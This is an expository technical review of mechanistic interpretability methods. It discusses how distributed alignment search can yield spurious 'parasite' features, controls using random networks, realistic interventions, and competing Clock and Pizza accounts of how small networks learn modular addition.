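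The second task was two-digit addition, where a published benchmark had proposed the carry as a plausible variable for DAS to find. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a one because the units add up to 11, while 18 + 11 = 29 requires no carry. If a model represents the carry separately, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to produce this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers over 99% of such sums correctly. The new map succeeded at layer 20 in at least 96.6% of tests.

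The success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses a carry variable at this location, even one that rotations cannot isolate. Sutter and colleagues kept the same sums but trained the swap to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. It worked for every number, again in at least 96.6% of tests. A model that added 7 whenever the units carried would get those sums wrong, so the swap succeeded for a rule that Llama cannot be using.

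They also removed the plane that contains the two coordinates. Accuracy was then 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% with random planes removed. If the digits are random, 45% of pairs of units digits add up to 10 or more, so a model that never carried would get nearly half of its sums wrong. The model therefore does not need this plane, though it may have another copy of the carry or compensate for the loss in later layers. Sutter and colleagues also point out that a parasite feature does not rule out a real one, which the model might represent nonlinearly.

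### Comparing where inputs lie with where outputs change

Sutter and colleagues could map each plane because it has only two dimensions. They took points spread evenly across it, moved the activation of a randomly chosen prompt to each point, and recorded how the output changed.

In both suspicious cases, the ordinary inputs formed two clusters along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. Both clusters were in a central region where moving a prompt did not change the output, so placing a sum that needs no carry among the sums that need one did not add 10 to the answer. For comparison, the researchers fitted the same kind of map to real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Singular and plural subjects were each in the region where the model writes the matching verb form.

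The sweep is informative because it sets both coordinates. The original swap changes only one, which can move the activation away from both clusters and into a region where the output changes. Changing both moves the base activation to the source activation's position, and in the parasitic cases the output does not change.

The positions of the clusters are better evidence than the right angle between the diagonals, because stretching the plane changes angles but cannot move a cluster from one output region to another. The test is harder to apply to larger subspaces, because one cannot draw them or cover them with evenly spaced points.

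Sutter and colleagues argue that joining causally unrelated directions is inherently unfaithful to the network. They do not define "causally unrelated" precisely, but they suggest that two directions may be unrelated if they concern properties that have nothing to do with each other in the training data, or if moving along one does not affect the output boundary set by the other. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first criterion, but carrying and adding 10 do not, because arithmetic connects them. The case against the carry variable therefore depends on the sweep, the ablation and the other numbers from 1 to 9.

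### Three rival explanations of a pronoun

DAS can also support several explanations of the same behaviour. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies how models choose pronouns when a text mentions two people. In one example, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day" and a customer felt energetic because "she had slept deeply". The model then has to fill in the pronoun in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair".

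The researchers considered three mechanisms. Under group binding, the model retrieves the pronoun that the text has attached to the technician ("they"). Under recency, it repeats the latest pronoun ("she"). Under stereotype, it uses the pronoun it associates with technicians ("he"). They fitted each mechanism with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. These are the IIAs at the best layer for each mechanism, where random guessing among the three pronouns would score about 33%:

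| Model | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 78% | 74% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 78% | 78% | 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94% | 64% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 62% | 72% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 76% | 84% |

Some of this success could come from examples where two mechanisms predict the same pronoun. Trinley and colleagues therefore built three more datasets, each intended to isolate one mechanism, and trained all three kinds of subspace on each dataset. In Qwen2.5 7B, all nine scores were between 82% and 100%.

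They conclude that the three mechanisms are active at the same time and compete. The IIAs are consistent with this, but also with a less interesting explanation. If the model's activations contain all three candidate pronouns, and some direction controls which one the model writes, a trained subspace might connect any of the three to the output. One could check for this by training a subspace for a rule that no one expects the model to follow, as Sutter and colleagues did with numbers other than 10.

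Trinley and colleagues also tested each trained subspace on the other datasets. In Gemma, the recency subspace was quite specific, scoring 99% on the recency dataset, 12% on group binding and 0% on stereotype. In Qwen it was less specific, scoring 90%, 78% and 53%. The group binding and stereotype subspaces behaved alike in most models, and the researchers regard them as overlapping.

A further analysis combined the three mechanisms in a small model that predicts the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Its predictions had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 to the language models' own probabilities, where 1 means identical. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the three mechanisms together scored 0.970, while recency alone scored 0.966, group binding alone 0.949 and stereotype alone 0.932, so a high score does not show that the model needs all three. The analysis also swapped the whole residual stream instead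 of the trained subspaces, so it cannot confirm that those subspaces are the right ones.

Better evidence of competition comes from removing attention heads. Removing 11 heads that appeared to copy the pronoun attached to an occupation reduced OLMo 2 1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Qwen, removing one head that appeared to repeat pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. The Qwen result suggests that this head normally interferes with the right answer, though each test used only 50 examples. Trinley and colleagues link both group binding and stereotype to the kind of head removed from OLMo, so the experiment does not separate those two mechanisms.

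### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Sutter had already published a more general result with a different group of co-authors. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, DAS can match a network to any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
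2. Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every ordinary input.

The proof constructs a map that computes the algorithm itself. Because the real numbers are uncountable, the map can give every activation that can occur its own number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the entire input and is enough to look up the value of any variable.

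A swap combines a coordinate from the source with the remaining coordinates from the base. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map's inverse can send it to any unused activation. The combination identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The inverse sends the combination to an activation that makes the network give that answer. The third assumption and the continuity of the network guarantee enough such activations for each combination to have its own.

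For example, suppose a network adds three digits, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source. Under the hypothesis that the network adds the first two digits first, the swap should give 9 + 3 = 12. Under the hypothesis that it adds the last two first, the swap should give 1 + 12 = 13. One map sends the combined coordinates to an activation that produces 12, and another sends them to an activation that produces 13. Both hypotheses therefore reach an IIA of 100% on the same network, whichever way it adds.

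Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Limiting the map to linear functions assumes that the network represents its variables linearly, which is sometimes false. Removing the limit makes a perfect IIA uninformative.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find one. They used reversible neural networks of various sizes as alignment maps.

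They began with a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects match. With linear maps, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stops keeping the two comparisons separate. With the more flexible maps, IIA was almost perfect in all three layers. The most flexible map also reached over 80% IIA in a network with random weights. But every kind of map stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer. The researchers attribute this to the size of their maps, since the activations still seemed to identify the first object.

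A further experiment used indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was the order in which the two names occur. Only the two larger models learn the task, but with a flexible map, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The random models cannot do the task, so they do not meet the theorem's fifth assumption. The experiment therefore shows that the problem also occurs in cases the proof does not cover.

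The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer map, IIA was nearly perfect before and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training, and the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Training therefore seems to make the order of the names available to simpler maps.

IIA fell from perfect to low when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. The maps had learned something that transferred to new sentences with familiar names, but not a general way to read and change the order of two names.

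### Limiting the map and testing it on new inputs

Limiting DAS to linear maps rules out the lookup construction in the proof, which must treat every activation separately, but it does not rule out parasite features. The number of adjustable parameters also does not measure how much freedom a map has. For carrying in Llama, three extra parameters, which let the map read along one direction and write along another, were enough to turn failure into near-perfect success. A linear limit can also exclude the right explanation, as it did for small sequence-copying networks that mark position by magnitude.

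Another option is to report IIA for a range of maps, from simple to complex. For the largest Pythia model, this shows a change during training that is not visible in the eight-layer map's score. But researchers have no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues point out in the 2025 study that similar disagreements about probes remain unresolved. Even their linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

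A control task can help to interpret such a score. For DAS, training the map to make Llama's answers change by 7 with the carry serves the same purpose as random word labels do for a probe. If the same kind of map does equally well with a rule that the model cannot be following, the map's flexibility is enough to explain the original score. If it fails on the control, that explanation becomes less likely, provided the control is about as easy to fit as the original hypothesis.

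Testing on new inputs rules out maps that only memorise their training examples, and it exposed the maps that depended on familiar names. A parasite feature can still pass this test, because both of the directions it joins may generalise. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". Sutter and colleagues trained a map to control the sentiment with the topic, food or entertainment. On sentences with new nouns and adjectives, swaps between topics multiplied the probability of the chosen label relative to the other by about 37. Swaps within a topic also shifted the sentiment, so the fit was imperfect, but testing on new vocabulary did not show that the connection was false.

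### Comparing with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems and needs similar controls.

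The paper's example uses BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components of the activations correlate with whether a sentence is positive, at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicts the sentiment better than chance. The correlations are no longer significant after correcting for the number of components tested. But the probe can use real information about the sentences, because even an untrained network produces different activations for different words.

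The proposed control reruns the entire analysis on the same architecture with random weights and tests whether the trained network gives a significantly larger effect. According to the paper, this eliminates some false discoveries from probing and makes other effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers, or use a partly trained checkpoint. These comparisons help separate what the network learned in particular layers, or late in training, from what its inputs and architecture already provide.

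This control would be decisive for the flexible maps in Pythia, because an IIA of 100% in a trained model is no evidence of learning if an untrained model also scores 100%. The control is less likely to detect parasite features. During training, Llama probably learned the direction that changes sums by 10, so a random network might not have one. The carry map could then score higher than the control without showing that Llama carries in this way.

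Random networks also cannot help researchers choose between explanations that all fit the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability and describes two causes. In underspecification, the observations are too limited to tell the explanations apart, and allowing fewer kinds of explanation can help. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, so researchers need more targeted interventions. If Trinley and colleagues are right that several mechanisms compete to choose a pronoun, their case is closer to overdetermination, and a targeted intervention such as removing individual heads can help.

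### Keeping edited activations realistic

The lookup construction and many parasite features use activations that no ordinary input produces. One response is to keep edited activations close to ordinary ones, but this is difficult because even simple swaps can create unusual states. For example, if the activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping coordinates has this problem for almost every shape except a box aligned with the axes. It also shows that edits based on average differences, SAE reconstructions and Boundless DAS all moved activations away from their usual distribution in real models.

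Such an edit can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's examples, a small network computes the score

$$\begin{aligned} s = {} & \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ & + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \end{aligned}$$

and a positive score means class A. The two possible activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the two for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third term is zero for all four. To turn a B into an A, one might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). For the first B activation, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and a score of 0.5, as intended. But the whole score comes from the third term, which the network never uses for a real A.

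The paper suggests moving such edits back to the nearest weighted average of real class A activations. Here, that gives the exact average of the two real A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero, so the edit no longer works. This exposes the unusual pathway, but it also shows a problem with the remedy, because the network does not classify even this average as an A. A point between two ordinary activations may itself be unlike anything the network normally produces.

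An unusual activation may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, an additional input can raise the score of a third class, C. When this input is 0.8, the network still assigns the unedited B activation to class B, but it assigns the edited one to class C. An experimenter who tested the edit only with lower values of this input would see the expected class A and miss this effect.

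The paper's main remedy is to add a penalty when training the alignment map. After a swap, the edited activation should represent a known set of variable values, and the penalty pulls it towards the average activation of real inputs with those values. In a test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the edited activations more realistic without reducing IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training with this penalty alone reduced the distance between edited and ordinary activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Maps trained this way also transferred better to classes left out of training.

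The evidence for better transfer comes only from synthetic tasks, and smaller deviations can still activate an unusual pathway. A parasite feature may not look unusual. Sutter and colleagues point out that making gender control verb number can move the activation to where those for plural subjects normally lie. The activation would then look ordinary among all the model's activations, but not among those for singular subjects.

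Comparing the edited activation with activations from inputs that have the intended values is therefore more informative than measuring its distance from activations in general. In Llama, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should produce an activation like that of 20 + 61, where the tens also add up to 8 and the answer also ends in 1, but without a carry. If the edited activation gives 81 but differs from the activations for such sums in ways that affect later layers, the swap has changed the answer without reproducing the model's normal state for a sum with no carry.

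## Modular addition: one circular representation and rival accounts of the algorithm

Researchers can run a small network on every possible input and inspect all its weights, and still disagree about how it computes its answers. Networks that add modulo 59 are the best-known example. Adding modulo 59 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each input is a number from 0 to 58, so there are 3,481 possible pairs. Each number is a separate token, so before training the network has no information about which numbers are neighbours.

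### Why the numbers form circles

After 58 comes 0 again, so the numbers fit naturally on a circle. Trained networks often embed the number *a* as

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59},$$

where the whole number *k* is the frequency. With *k* = 1, consecutive numbers are next to each other. With *k* = 17, going from one number to the next means moving 17 places around the circle. On either circle, adding *b* means turning through the angle *wb*, and the turn wraps around by itself. Networks usually have several such circles with different frequencies.

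*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular layout as a robust regularity across studies. The layout contradicts neural collapse, a theory of classifiers that predicts 58 dimensions for this task instead of two. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how training can produce the layout. A neuron's random initial weights are a mixture of all the frequencies. Early in training, each frequency grows separately. It grows faster if it starts larger and if the neuron's input and output weights are already well aligned at that frequency, so one frequency eventually dominates. They prove this for small initial weights and neurons that square their input, and they also observe single-frequency neurons in networks with ReLU.

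Networks can also learn modular addition without arranging the numbers in a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied a strict test for circles to one-layer transformers that had learned the task perfectly, and only 34% passed. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers in lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later work and distinguished two algorithms among the circular ones.

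### Two ways to add on a circle

Neel Nanda and several co-authors had already described one algorithm in 2023, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It multiplies the coordinates of the two embeddings to add their angles:

$$\begin{aligned} \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb &= \cos w(a+b), \\ \cos wa \sin wb + \sin wa \cos wb &= \sin w(a+b). \end{aligned}$$

The output layer then compares this point with the point for each possible answer *c*. The dot product of the two is the logit

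$$Q_{abc} = \cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

The second algorithm, the Pizza, starts from the same embeddings but averages them:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The average lies inside the circle. It points in the direction of half the required angle or, when the first factor is negative, in the opposite direction. The network therefore has to double the angle and ignore the sign. Absolute values can do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. If the average is (*x*, *y*), then

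$$\begin{aligned} |x| - |y| &\approx \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos w(a+b), \\ \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt2} &\approx \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \sin w(a+b). \end{aligned}$$

Comparing this point with each answer gives the logit

$$Q_{abc} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

ReLU layers can easily compute absolute values, since |*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*), whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs.

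For 10 + 5 with *k* = 1, each step is about 6.1 degrees, and the embeddings are (0.485, 0.875) and (0.862, 0.508). The Clock's products give (−0.027, 1.000), which is exactly the point for 15, at 91.5 degrees. The Pizza's average is (0.673, 0.691), and the absolute values turn it into (−0.018, 0.952), at 91.1 degrees. The nearest answer is still 15, since 14 and 16 are each about six degrees away.

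The sum 52 + 22 also gives 15, but these two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. Their average is only (0.019, 0.019), close to the centre. The formulas give these logits:

| Sum | Clock: logit of 15 | Clock: lead over 14 and 16 | Pizza: logit of 15 | Pizza: lead over 14 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 5 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.965 | 0.0055 |
| 52 + 22 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.027 | 0.00015 |

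In the Pizza algorithm, the correct answer's lead is about 36 times smaller for the opposite pair, so a little noise could change the answer. Using more circles helps, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. With *k* = 17, the factor for 52 and 22 is 0.44 instead of 0.027. The Clock also benefits from several circles, since the closest wrong answer has a logit of 0.994 on any single circle.

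### Tests that separated two networks

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, one with standard attention and one with attention weights fixed to be the same for both numbers. With fixed weights, attention could add the embeddings but not multiply them. Both networks had circular embeddings.

Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit. It is the average cosine similarity between $\partial Q_{abc}/\partial E_a$ and $\partial Q_{abc}/\partial E_b$ over a sample of triples. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so its two gradients are identical. The Clock's gradients are unit vectors at the angles $w(c-b)$ and $w(c-a)$, so their cosine similarity is $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages zero over all pairs.

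The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit of the correct answer. It is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the logit depends only on the difference, as in the Pizza algorithm, and close to 1 if the difference explains almost none of the logit's variation.

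| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention | Ideal Pizza | Ideal Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% | 100% | 0% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0 | undefined |

The constant-attention network is close to the ideal Pizza on both measures. Its architecture almost guarantees high gradient symmetricity, because everything after the embeddings, apart from one skip connection, depends on their sum. High symmetricity is weak evidence for a Pizza, since the network could process that sum in some other way, so Zhong and colleagues use gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock and treat distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza.

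The evidence that the standard-attention network is a Clock is weaker. Its gradient symmetricity is well above zero. Distance irrelevance is undefined for an ideal Clock because the correct answer always has the same logit, which leaves no variation to explain. The network's score of 0.85 therefore describes variation that the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues were surprised to find that, with one circle left in the embeddings, this network's logits depend on *a* + *b*. They suggest that the last step of the algorithm is imprecise.

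Keeping only two principal components of the embeddings at a time isolated individual circles. With one circle, the constant-attention network still answered 32.8% of sums correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers. The standard-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. On each of the constant-attention network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

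The 75% does not mean that the network is partly a Clock. The two formulas differ only by the factor $|\cos u|$, where $u = w(a-b)/2$, so their squared correlation is

$$\frac{(E|\cos u|)^2}{E[\cos^2 u]} = \frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2} = \frac{8}{\pi^2} \approx 0.81.$$

The Clock formula would explain about 81% of the variance in the logits even if a network implemented the Pizza algorithm perfectly. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) got the same figure when they tested each formula on synthetic logits generated by the other. A high score for one formula is therefore informative only if the other formula scores lower, as it did here.

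Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention weights between constant and standard. Networks with attention closer to standard tended to score as Clocks, and the others as Pizzas. Wider networks needed attention closer to standard before they scored as Clocks. But architecture does not fully determine how a network scores. After several tries, they found a network of width 1,024 with fully standard attention that scored as a Pizza. Its gradient symmetricity was 99.5% and its distance irrelevance was 0.156.

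### The same disc in both networks

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, challenge the division into two algorithms. The first, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looks at the inputs to individual neurons in the feed-forward layer, before the ReLU. In nearly all the networks they trained, including those with standard attention, a first-layer neuron's input was close to a sum of two waves:

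$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa + \varphi_L) + \cos(wb + \varphi_R).$$

The Clock predicts instead that the neurons receive waves in *a* + *b*, because attention has already added the angles. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the first-layer inputs with fitted sums of two waves, accuracy was unaffected in most of the settings they tried. This is good evidence that the network can answer correctly without attention multiplying the embeddings.

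McCracken and colleagues propose that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Addition modulo 59 does not split into smaller problems in this way, because 59 is prime. But a neuron with a single frequency is active only when the right answer lies in a certain stretch of its circle, which they call an approximate coset. Different frequencies put different numbers near each other, so a few circles together can single out one answer.

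They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their theorem implies that with four random frequencies, the right answer has at least a 50% chance of outscoring every wrong one by at least a tenth of the maximum score. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama similarly splits the computation among groups of neurons, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, when it calculates the time four hours after 18:00.

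Under this account, the Clock and the Pizza can still differ. In the theorem, each answer's score is a sum of terms $\cos w(a+b-c)$, without the factor that distinguishes the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which a programmer can implement with different data structures. They accept that quite different circuits could compute the same features.

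Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, where they argue that networks with constant attention and networks with standard attention implement the same algorithm. They downloaded a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and applied principal component analysis to the inputs of one group in each network. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the 3,481 pairs filled a disc. The Pizza algorithm's averages form the same disc, while the Clock algorithm's angle sums would lie on a circle.

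A theorem explains where the disc comes from. Expanding the two waves gives

$$\begin{aligned} N(a,b) = {} & \cos\varphi_L \cos wa - \sin\varphi_L \sin wa \\ & + \cos\varphi_R \cos wb - \sin\varphi_R \sin wb. \end{aligned}$$

Every neuron in the group is therefore a weighted sum of the same four quantities, and the table of all their inputs has a rank of at most 4. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the expression simplifies to

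$$\cos\varphi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\varphi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb).$$

The rank is then 2, and the two quantities are the coordinates of $E_a + E_b$. If the phases are independent, the rank is 4 and the pairs form a torus, a ring-shaped surface with one angle for each number. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

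The share of a neuron's variance that lies in the disc measures how closely the phases match. If the phases differ by δ, the expected share outside the disc is $\sin^2(\delta/2)$, so 99% inside corresponds to a typical difference of about 11 degrees. Hundreds of further training runs gave similar results. The pairs of numbers that activated neurons most strongly had nearly the same distribution in networks with constant and standard attention. The distance between these two distributions was 0.034, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the distribution for networks that receive the embeddings side by side.

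The theorem alone does not rule out the Clock, because it assumes that every neuron receives a sum of two waves. The case against the Clock is that this assumption fits the networks well, though not perfectly. According to an appendix, some neurons in the standard-attention networks also receive a wave in *a* + *b*, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts there as a weak nonlinearity.

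### What the shared disc leaves open

The disc is compatible with both formulas. Write the average as $(x, y) = r(\cos s, \sin s)$, where *s* is half the required angle and $r = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}$. The network could double the angle with absolute values. It could also use squares, because $(x^2 - y^2,\ 2xy) = r^2(\cos 2s, \sin 2s)$, and it could divide the result by $r^2$. Each method leads to a different logit for the right answer:

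| Operation on the average | Logit of the right answer | 10 + 5 | 52 + 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | $\lvert r\rvert$ | 0.965 | 0.027 |
| Squares | $r^2$ | 0.931 | 0.0007 |
| Squares, divided by $r^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the Clock formula. All three formulas start from the same disc and give the right answer the highest logit for every pair. Finding the disc in both networks therefore shows that their neurons receive similar information, but not that they process it the same way.

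He and colleagues narrowed down the operation by training networks on addition modulo 23, with the two inputs added before a ReLU layer, and replacing the ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |*z*|, *z*² and *z*⁴, but fell to about 4%, or chance, with *z* and *z*³. The networks therefore need the even part of the ReLU, the part that treats *z* and −*z* alike, as the Pizza requires. But the absolute value and the square work equally well, so accuracy cannot show which of the two formulas the logits follow.

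The square also shows how the Pizza's weakness affects the final answer. Since $\cos^2 u = \tfrac12(1 + \cos 2u)$,

$$\begin{aligned} \cos^2\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos w(a+b-c) = {} & \tfrac12 \cos w(a+b-c) \\ & + \tfrac14 \cos w(2a-c) + \tfrac14 \cos w(2b-c). \end{aligned}$$

Summed over all frequencies, the first term peaks at the right answer, and the other two peak half as high at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 10 + 5, the network gives the highest score to 15 but also raises the scores of 20 and 10.

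The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured also partly survive the challenge. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both measures over all possible triples or pairs. The scores of the two kinds of network overlapped, so neither measure always identifies the kind of attention. But the distance between the distributions of gradient symmetricity was 0.775, which they rate as a very strong difference in their table but call small in the text. They also conclude from these measures that both kinds of transformer are far from simple vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that both are nearly the same as a network that adds the embeddings.

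Two networks could agree on all 3,481 sums and still have different gradients, because gradients measure the effect of small changes to an embedding, and no input produces such changes. Distance irrelevance is calculated only from outputs on real inputs, so if two networks differ on it, their outputs vary differently across those inputs.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that such a difference should not exist. They infer that the logits in both networks must depend on the distance between *a* and *b*, because the neurons are most active when *a* and *b* are close on the circle and the weights from the neurons to the logits are fixed. This does not follow, because fixed weights can combine the neurons so that much of the dependence cancels.

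A network can even produce the Clock's logits without multiplying its inputs. Suppose that the two phases are independent, as in the torus, and that a neuron's effect on answer *c* is proportional to $\cos(wc + \varphi_L + \varphi_R)$, as McCracken and colleagues' model assumes. With many neurons whose phases cover all combinations evenly, the logit is proportional to

$$\iint \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(wa+\varphi_L) + \cos(wb+\varphi_R)\big) \cos(wc + \varphi_L + \varphi_R)\, d\varphi_L\, d\varphi_R.$$

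Substituting $\alpha = wa + \varphi_L$ and $\beta = wb + \varphi_R$ removes *a* and *b* from the ReLU. The result is a positive constant times $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which does not depend on the distance.

Sager and colleagues used distance irrelevance to check which algorithm their networks had learned. The networks, which receive the two numbers side by side, scored between 0.976 and 0.990. Sager and colleagues reasonably conclude that none of the networks is a Pizza. But the high scores do not show that the networks multiply as the Clock does, because a torus would also produce them.

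Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Both kinds of network represent numbers as points on circles and combine several frequencies, and their neurons mostly receive sums of two waves. The evidence no longer supports the original account of the Clock, in which attention adds the angles before the feed-forward layer. But the networks' logits can still depend on the inputs in different ways, and the shared disc does not explain how the networks compute those logits.

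### How the feed-forward layer doubles the angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out this missing step for networks with constant attention. They found from the weights that nearly every neuron has one main frequency. At that frequency, the neuron's input is a wave with phase φ and its effect on the logits is a wave with phase 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The same doubled phase appears in the networks studied by He and colleagues, who also showed that training drives the weights towards it.

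With $r = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}$ as before, the neurons at one frequency together add the following to the logit of *c*, apart from a weight $m_i$ for each neuron:

$$|r| \sum_i m_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\pm\cos\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \varphi_i\big)\Big) \cos(wc + 2\varphi_i).$$

The sign is that of *r*. Each term is like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so the sum approximates an integral over φ. With a plus sign, let $\theta = \tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \varphi$. The second cosine becomes $\cos\big(w(c-a-b) + 2\theta\big)$, which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels by symmetry, leaving

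$$\cos w(a+b-c) \int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \cos\theta \cos 2\theta \, d\theta = \tfrac23 \cos w(a+b-c).$$

A minus sign gives the same result because it is equivalent to adding π to φ, which adds a full turn to 2φ. The layer as a whole therefore doubles the angle and ignores the sign of the average, as the Pizza algorithm requires, although no single neuron has to do either.

This account also explains a puzzling result from Yip and colleagues. The Clock formula fit the complete logits of a constant-attention network better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. They then split the ReLU into *z*/2 and |*z*|/2. For the logits that come from the absolute value alone, the Pizza formula fit better, with 0.99 against 0.85. The network does carry out the Pizza's main step, but other contributions to the logits obscure it.

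The other contributions come mainly from a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. Taken separately, it adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

For 52 + 22, the first factor is almost exactly +1, so this term supports the right answer where the Pizza is weakest. For 10 + 5, the factor is −0.86 and the term works against the right answer, but the Pizza's signal is strong there. Adding the term to the Pizza's signal makes the logits depend less on the distance between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues had found a term of the same form in extra circles at double the frequency. They thought it unimportant because accuracy was still 99.7% without those circles, but it matters more for identifying the algorithm from the complete logits.

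Running the layer on all 3,481 pairs could also establish that it doubles the angle, but would not explain why the weights have that effect. Zhong and colleagues had used the weights of one related network to write out the 44 ReLU terms for one of its circles. They plotted the sum of these terms, which closely followed a wave of twice the frequency. Their formula is accurate, but it is essentially a list of the layer's weights. The integral replaces the list with a rule about phases that could have turned out to be false.

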